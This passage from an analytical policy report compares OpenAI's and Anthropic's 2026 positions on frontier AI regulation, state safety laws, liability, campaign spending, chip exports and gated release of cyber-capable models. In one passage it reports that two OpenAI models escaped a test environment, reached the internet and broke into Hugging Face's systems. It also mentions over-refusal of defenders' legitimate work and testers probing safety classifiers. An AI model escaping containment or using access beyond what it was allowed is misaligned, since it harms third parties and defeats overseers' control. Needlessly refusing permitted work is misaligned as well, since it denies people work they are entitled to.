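Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint clause by clause. Khan thinks giving companies automatic permission when the tester misses its deadline is a serious flaw, because the rule binds them least when the tester is most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead. Funding is part of the problem. An early House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, which is less than a week of OpenAI's revenue. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but CAISI would have to hire people whom the laboratories pay far more.

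Khan also points out that several of the tests do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the blueprint would have CAISI develop measures with the companies it tests. Some company involvement is unavoidable because the laboratories employ most of the experts, but a company that helps to define the danger level may be able to set it just above its next model's capabilities. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI write and publish the final methods.

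The annual audits have a similar weakness. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. The company would also choose and pay the auditor. Khan asks why private auditors are necessary when there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government inspectors could cover that many, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

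She also notes that OpenAI defines safety narrowly. The blueprint does not cover fraud, discrimination, privacy or job losses. This matches what Altman told Politico in October about accepting scams but not catastrophes. Anthropic's proposals leave out most of the same harms.

### Overriding the states

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". States would pass similar safety laws, Congress would copy their common provisions into a federal law, and that law would override state rules on the same frontier risks. States would keep control of matters such as child protection and the environmental effects of data centres.

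In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said states should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned them against "mission creep" into national security or highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts with access to secret information should handle. He was right that a state government would struggle to test whether a model can help design a virus, but it could require someone else to run the test. Its lack of expertise is therefore a weak reason to stop it from setting a higher standard.

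Timing is a harder problem because the blueprint would override state laws once the federal framework was "in place", which could mean when Congress passes it or when CAISI can carry out the tests. Khan fears that Congress will override state laws years before the federal system works. Congress could copy the states' disclosure rules almost immediately, but during those years states could not require more than disclosure, and CAISI could not yet test anything.

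The first bill to raise this problem was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that preceded their FRONTIER Act. It covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have had to publish safety reports before releasing new models, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and set up a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

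Lehane called the two representatives' proposal "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. OpenAI's own blueprint had asked for more, since it would make federal testing compulsory and put no time limit on overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the representatives' draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its pre-emption made it worse than no law. Pre-emption also met resistance from Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, who called it a "non-starter".

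### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Altman later called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Within days Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's blueprint would withhold that kind of power from CAISI, though the bill would give it to a different department and reserve it for emergencies. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI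 Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) that Altman met lawmakers on 29 July and told reporters afterwards that he supported federal AI legislation.

OpenAI's requests became more specific in August, when it asked California to add rules to its AI safety law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One proposed rule would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident. A developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing if its model got past another organisation's security during development or testing and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

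The fullest account of OpenAI's position since then is *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post of 9 September. Lehane asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national rules before it adjourned, which meant by December. In addition to the requests in the June blueprint, he asked that developers be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and that governments set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said a recent jump in capabilities had made the company reconsider.

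Lehane did not say who would enforce a standard for stopping. The rest of his post suggests that OpenAI would, because he describes the company stopping its own models under its own preparedness framework. If a government could enforce the standard, OpenAI would have accepted something close to the blocking power Anthropic proposed. On disclosure, Anthropic's June framework would give a developer 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident. OpenAI supports federal reporting but was still working out which incidents to include.

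The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane's answer, like Anthropic's, is that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Requiring by law what companies already do is also useful, because otherwise they can stop when it becomes expensive. The article also lists a compulsory alignment check before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane describes that check as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model, GPT-6 Astra.

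On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's proposed requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal requirement of that kind. The blueprint had proposed annual audits in June, but OpenAI was now backing them in a bill. OpenAI also endorsed three narrower bills that day, according to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026): the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was keener on talks between the parties in the Senate Commerce Committee.

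The FRONTIER Act would also let an attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous model, and we can't infer from Lehane's support for the audits that OpenAI accepts this power. The blueprint leaves release decisions to developers, and a court order would override them. But OpenAI could accept the court's role without giving CAISI a veto, which makes this an obvious place for a compromise. Anthropic's October draft would also have a judge decide whether to block a model. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on that draft, though it would presumably prefer the pre-emption to the blocking power.

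Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model and that the model acts as they intend. Like the licence he proposed in 2023, this rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe, but OpenAI now judges its own case. No outsider could overrule its engineers if they thought Heron's virus problem was minor.

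### The two companies side by side

In April, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people could sue AI developers over catastrophes, while Anthropic opposed it and backed a competing bill, according to Munis (2026). SB 3444 covered events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It would protect a developer that had published its safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains. Suppose Heron's developer carelessly missed the virus problem and 200 people died. Carelessness is less serious than recklessness, so the bill would probably protect the company from the families' claims. Under Amodei's November principles, the families could still sue.

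OpenAI's June blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", or general exemptions from liability. The Illinois protection came with conditions, so OpenAI could argue that it was never a blanket one and that the blueprint is not the reversal it sounds like. Khan notes that the blueprint does not say how careful a company must be to avoid liability, and in Heron's case that standard would decide whether the families won.

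Open-weight models divide the companies less than their public statements suggest. Both warned policymakers about powerful open models in July, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported, but only OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights. Lehane wrote in September that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI's blueprint does not exempt open models, so CAISI would test a sufficiently capable one like any other. If a model did badly in the test, its developer could publish it anyway under OpenAI's plan, whereas the government could stop publication under Anthropic's.

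The table uses each company's most recent detailed position.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable models, from a handful of large laboratories; no numerical threshold | Models at or near the frontier; in June, more than 10²⁵ operations and a very large developer | Agreement |
| Who tests | CAISI before release, plus certified private assessors and yearly audits | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside each company | Difference of degree |
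| Who can block a release | Not CAISI; the developer decides | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable | Opposition |
| Liability | No blanket exemptions; backed conditional protection in Illinois | Companies that follow the law remain liable for carelessness | Difference of degree |
| Pre-emption | Federal law replaces state laws on frontier safety | Federal law is mainly a minimum; states may go further in most areas | Opposition |
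| Open-weight models | Same federal test, but no power to stop publication; wary of rules aimed at open weights | Same tests, with a power to stop publication | Difference of degree |

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic differed only in degree on pre-emption. Anthropic's draft that month would have overridden state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, the three things Lehane wanted states to require until Congress acted. Amodei moved away from OpenAI's position only in November.

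The disagreement over blocking is older and probably firmer. Altman has opposed prior approval since at least May 2025. He held that position under friendly and suspicious officials, and before and after OpenAI's models broke into another company. He could still change his position, since he argued for a much stronger power in 2023.

### Selling advanced chips to China

Both companies also want the government to control who can buy the chips that frontier models run on. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. Both companies buy these chips in enormous quantities, so they may benefit when Nvidia has fewer other customers.

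Amodei argued for export controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheaply trained model had led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. He wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips, and that whether China got them would decide between a "unipolar" world, in which the United States and its allies have the strongest AI, and a "bipolar" one. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* reports that he saw DeepSeek as evidence that the controls were working. He reasoned that companies spend the savings from efficiency on more powerful models. A laboratory that can do twice as much with each chip therefore has more reason to want chips, and its rivals have more reason to deny them. When the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei compared the decision to selling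 nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Altman talks more about spreading American AI than about withholding chips. His "commercial diplomacy" would combine export controls with a push to sell American AI to friendly countries. He argues that technology reflects the values of the people who build it, so allied countries should get a democratic version before an authoritarian government offers them its own. In the summer of 2026 he proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed them. This resembles the coalition of democracies that Amodei wants, though Amodei places more emphasis on keeping chips from countries outside it.

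OpenAI's formal position on China is close to Anthropic's, although The Next Web presents Altman and Amodei as wanting different remedies. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and treats a lead in computing as part of frontier safety. Altman has sounded less convinced. In August 2025 he told reporters his instinct was that limiting China's supply of chips would not work, because China might build its own factories or find another way around the limits. Chinese laboratories have since come close to the American frontier, for example with Kimi K3 in July 2026. This supports Altman's argument, but Amodei can answer that they did it partly by training on American models' outputs and would be further along with more chips.

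In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ over countries that are neither democracies nor enemies. OpenAI is a partner in a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which fits its policy of bringing American AI to friendly states before China supplies its own. Amodei's January 2026 essay listed undemocratic countries that host large data centres among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power. Chinese firms have also obtained restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, so each additional country with a large supply of chips gives American officials more to monitor. But Amodei told Anthropic staff in 2025 that the company would seek Gulf money even though he disliked enriching authoritarian governments, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

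## State safety laws and the campaign money spent over them

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so OpenAI and Anthropic had to take sides mostly on state bills when a vote was close. Fortune (2025) reported that the states had 741 AI bills pending in March 2025, and that OpenAI was complaining to the White House about "overly burdensome state laws". Few of those bills dealt with catastrophes. The most important state bills that did were California's SB 1047, which failed, and three later bills that became law in California, New York and Illinois.

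### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. An outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance every year, and companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, according to Fortune (2024).

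This bill would have made it illegal to sell Heron, the hypothetical model that helps novices make a dangerous virus. But its developer would not have needed anyone's approval first, so California would have had to discover the problem and go to court.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and companies out of California, and that such rules should come from Congress. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to create a licensing agency.

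In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, mainly because it did not want the state to penalise companies for their safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators then narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. His letter was weaker than an endorsement, but much more favourable to the bill than OpenAI's.

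Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them, so it could miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

Anthropic's position later changed considerably. In 2024 it resisted letting one state act before a disaster, but Amodei's November 2026 principles would let the federal government bar a company from training a model at all.

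### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Advocates had also wanted mandatory outside audits, but California and New York both dropped them from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

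Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a testing agreement with the federal government. It got part of what it asked for, because the law lets companies comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Gizmodo writes that OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" the law, but its praise came after Newsom had signed the bill at the end of September.

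New York's RAISE Act started out much stricter. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that month that the company had no official position, but he found parts of the bill too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to smaller companies.

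In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's wording, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. She signed the bill later that month after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final law resembles California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and called for federal legislation.

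Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. He was right about SB 53, since Anthropic endorsed it while the outcome was still open and its main rival was asking for changes. His claim about RAISE is the weakest of the three. Anthropic may have helped privately, but in public it criticised the strict version and praised the mild one. Its clearest contribution to RAISE was probably its support for SB 53, the California law whose language Hochul borrowed.

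### The Illinois liability bill

In April 2026 the two companies took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state and local government relations, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

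The companies were arguing over Section 10(a) of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The clause would have protected a developer from liability if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a report on the model at release. It would have covered only harm that reached 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and that had certain causes, such as a biological weapon.

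Fernandez exaggerated slightly, because a reckless developer would still have been liable, as would a careless one whose model did less damage. If Heron's developer carelessly missed the virus problem and the virus killed or seriously injured 99 people, the victims could sue under ordinary law, but oddly, with one more victim the developer would be protected against all of them.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The bill listed subjects a safety protocol had to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no standard for the tests and no limit on risk. A developer could skip both documents if it had no good reason to expect the new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Developers had to follow the protocol only until release, so a company that later stopped monitoring for misuse might have kept its protection.

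Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind. For example, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for damage to neighboring property even if it was careful.

Limits on liability are sometimes defensible, because a laboratory that could lose everything in one lawsuit might hold back a model that would do a lot of good. Federal law caps what the owners of nuclear power stations must pay after an accident, partly for a similar reason, but it also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 would have protected developers without setting up a fund for the people they harmed.

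OpenAI changed its position within weeks. In mid-May Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped bring state and national standards together, and that some people had taken its silence about the liability protection as an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published the testimony and noted that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

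Her explanation is hard to accept, because the bill contained almost nothing besides protection from lawsuits. It did not require any company to publish a protocol or a report. Publishing them was only a condition of the protection, so without Section 10(a) developers would have had no reason to do it. The bill also let companies meet the conditions by agreeing to European rules or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, the same two routes that OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept the previous August. OpenAI may have cared most about those routes, but it could hardly have missed the bill's main provision.

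OpenAI gave up little by disowning the clause, since experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a floor vote, according to the bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### SB 315

OpenAI's support for a stricter Illinois bill is better evidence that its position had changed. Anthropic had been backing SB 3261, which combined rules on catastrophic risk with a child protection plan and made developers liable for some harms to children. The catastrophic risk provisions became SB 315, which left out the liability for harms to children. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in mid-May, about two weeks before the final vote. This appears to be the first time the company had backed mandatory outside audits in a state bill, according to Transformer.

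Trade groups were still fighting the bill at that point. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. A group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. OpenAI was therefore doing more than following the rest of the industry. The bill still passed easily. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it and that the House vote was unanimous.

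Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. It applies to the same very large developers as California's law. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier models and must explain each way the company has broken the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send it to the state.

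| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI before the final vote | Opposed | Asked for changes | No endorsement | Endorsed |
| Anthropic before the final vote | Cautiously favourable | Endorsed | No official position; critical | Endorsed first |
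| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Law, December 2025 | Law, July 2026 |

SB 315 would not keep Heron off the market. It would require the developer to summarise the risks when it released the model, and an auditor to check later whether the developer had followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped to shape the bill, acknowledged that a company can promise to do four things, do all four and have the auditor confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

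The fines are also small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its September 2026 revenue, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about ten minutes. A critical audit would probably worry OpenAI more than a fine, because customers and opposing lawyers could read the audit.

Amodei's claim about SB 315 is sound. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Fernandez said Anthropic was "the first AI lab to support this bill". Anthropic's support for SB 3261 in April, when OpenAI was still backing SB 3444, is consistent with this. But OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315 by the time legislators voted, so it did not resist audits to the end.

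OpenAI has since treated Illinois as a success for its strategy of getting states to pass similar laws. In a Daily Herald opinion article, it praised the audits as "a more rigorous accountability requirement". Lehane wrote in July that states could together create a "de facto national standard". Illinois legislators made a similar argument, estimating that the three states had about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market.

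All three states let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could still override the Illinois law outright.

Forkast lists the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September: SB 813, on independent risk assessments; AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors; SB 1119, on child safety; and AB 1864, on biological threats. Standards for auditors would partly address TechNet's complaint about Illinois.

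### Company money and personal money

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent similar amounts on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI spent $920,000, a record for each, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Meta spent $5.8 million. These figures don't show what each company asked officials to do.

Election spending is harder to attribute because much of it comes from individuals. The largest group favoring lighter regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Transformer reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by about March 2026.

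Andreessen Horowitz is one of Leading the Future's main backers. Transformer cites a New York Times analysis that found the firm was the biggest donor in the 2026 midterms, giving $115.5 million, though some of that may have gone elsewhere. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also donated to Leading the Future, but the $25 million gift from him that To Vima reported went to a different committee, the pro-Trump MAGA Inc.

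Transformer has called Leading the Future "OpenAI/a16z-backed" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz), but the OpenAI-linked money it identifies is Brockman's own. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group in May.

Anthropic's main contribution, the $20 million for Public First Action, came from the company itself, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported in February. In July, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the related super PAC Public First, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. was larger than the two combined.

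Some of this money passes from one political group to another. By May, Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, a candidate for Congress in San Francisco. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for the same seat. Anthropic had therefore funded a group whose spending could help the author of a law Anthropic had supported, but this does not show that Anthropic asked for the spending or knew about it.

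The two sides clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025. By February it had spent $1.1 million on advertisements against him, and Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. The attacks focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, although one of the super PAC's donors had co-founded Palantir. Voters who saw the advertisements would have learned little about the RAISE Act, but state legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might lead a super PAC to campaign against them.

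### How far donations show a company's policy

Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, were a poor guide to what the company would do in Illinois. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before the vote, while Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network opposed it. Brockman helps fund Leading the Future. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, expressed support only after the bill had passed.

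The donations are still relevant. Brockman helps to run OpenAI, and Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". A legislator facing a million dollars of hostile advertising may not care much whether the money came from the company or its president. OpenAI could also benefit if the group deters legislators from passing strict bills while the company endorses moderate ones, though there is no evidence that OpenAI planned this.

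Anthropic's $20 million was company money, which makes it stronger evidence, but it doesn't show which regulation Anthropic would accept. Anthropic's October draft bill, which came eight months later, angered safety advocates and would have overridden much of the Illinois law the company had been proud to support first.

Positions on particular bills are more informative than campaign donations. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is better evidence of the company's views than Brockman's donations are, because OpenAI testified for the bill under its own name. Its endorsement of SB 315, though late, deserves the same weight.

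### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that the Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands. Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the vote, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members.

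The groups favouring lighter regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

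Public First had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and the results only partly support it. Republicans lost all over the country, even in states they had held for decades. A committee that had backed Republicans in close races for an unrelated reason, such as their views on farming, would probably have seen many of them lose too. To show that AI money failed, someone would have to compare the candidates who received it with similar Republicans who did not.

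Some evidence suggests that the money could hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) describes a Democratic advertisement in North Carolina that attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate, for having an AI super PAC's support. The group found 136 federal and governors' races in which campaigns used messages about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to see this as a winning message. Its count shows that campaigns expected the message to work, but not whether it did.

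Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures restricting data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same interest in these measures because both need huge amounts of computing power. The measures did not address whether a government should be able to block a dangerous model.

The election may still matter greatly for that question. Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Wisor had argued in May that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal" on overriding state laws, and that each stronger state law improved their bargaining position. After the Illinois vote, Transformer predicted that any federal deal would have to include outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed annual audits in Illinois, so neither could easily object if the new Congress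 included audits in a federal bill.

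## Restricted release of models that can find security flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use a model that it considered too dangerous for the public. Six months later Altman complained about something similar. No American law required this restriction or gave anyone else a right to the model. OpenAI soon faced the same kind of decision. These decisions are good evidence of how each company thinks about control, because neither had to persuade Congress before acting.

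### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers have since fixed both.

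Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic gave the model only to defenders it had selected, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

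Anthropic decided who got access. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying the company for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose them because a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program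 to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this strong. By that estimate, its 200 or so members made up at most one in a thousand of those who would need access.

### How Anthropic widened access

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests. A biology student revising for an exam, for example, might get the weaker model's answer, with a notice explaining the switch. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity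 block.

The speed of this change is a little puzzling. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Seven days later it announced that it had them. Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. It had some evidence for its decision, since outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

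In August Anthropic began letting its business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they couldn't give it other instructions. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer than direct access, because someone who receives only a repair cannot steer the model towards an attack.

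Individuals could apply for direct access from 6 October, six months after the first announcement. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply for the lowest, which lets them use Mythos models for defensive work such as analysing malware. The two higher levels are for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest level, which covers systems such as power grids.

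### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started with a more open system, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. The programme let people who proved their identity use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer refusals. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

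OpenAI gave its strongest tool, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted. This version was trained to refuse fewer requests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that users could get basic access with a photograph of a government identity document but had to apply separately for the best tools.

Altman still saw a sharp contrast with Anthropic. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported on 22 April that he had called the handling of Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would err towards broader release.

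The joke was unfair about the money, since Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use, though it planned to charge afterwards. Altman had a better point about publicity, because warning that a product is dangerously good also advertises it. But such a warning can still be true, and within four months OpenAI gave a similar one about its own model.

The same spring, Altman announced that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to trusted "cyber defenders" and not to the general public, according to Hart's *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*. OpenAI then grouped its security work under the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as more open than Anthropic's programme "but still carefully gated".

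In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too much of their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, which helps with everyday defence. Red adds models trained for security work.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of requests for advanced work that could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's general model completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users, while its specialised model completed 95% for Red users. Individuals can now apply only for Blue. OpenAI's programme therefore looks more open than it is, because most of the individuals among its thousands of users cannot use its strongest security tools.

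### The Astra delay

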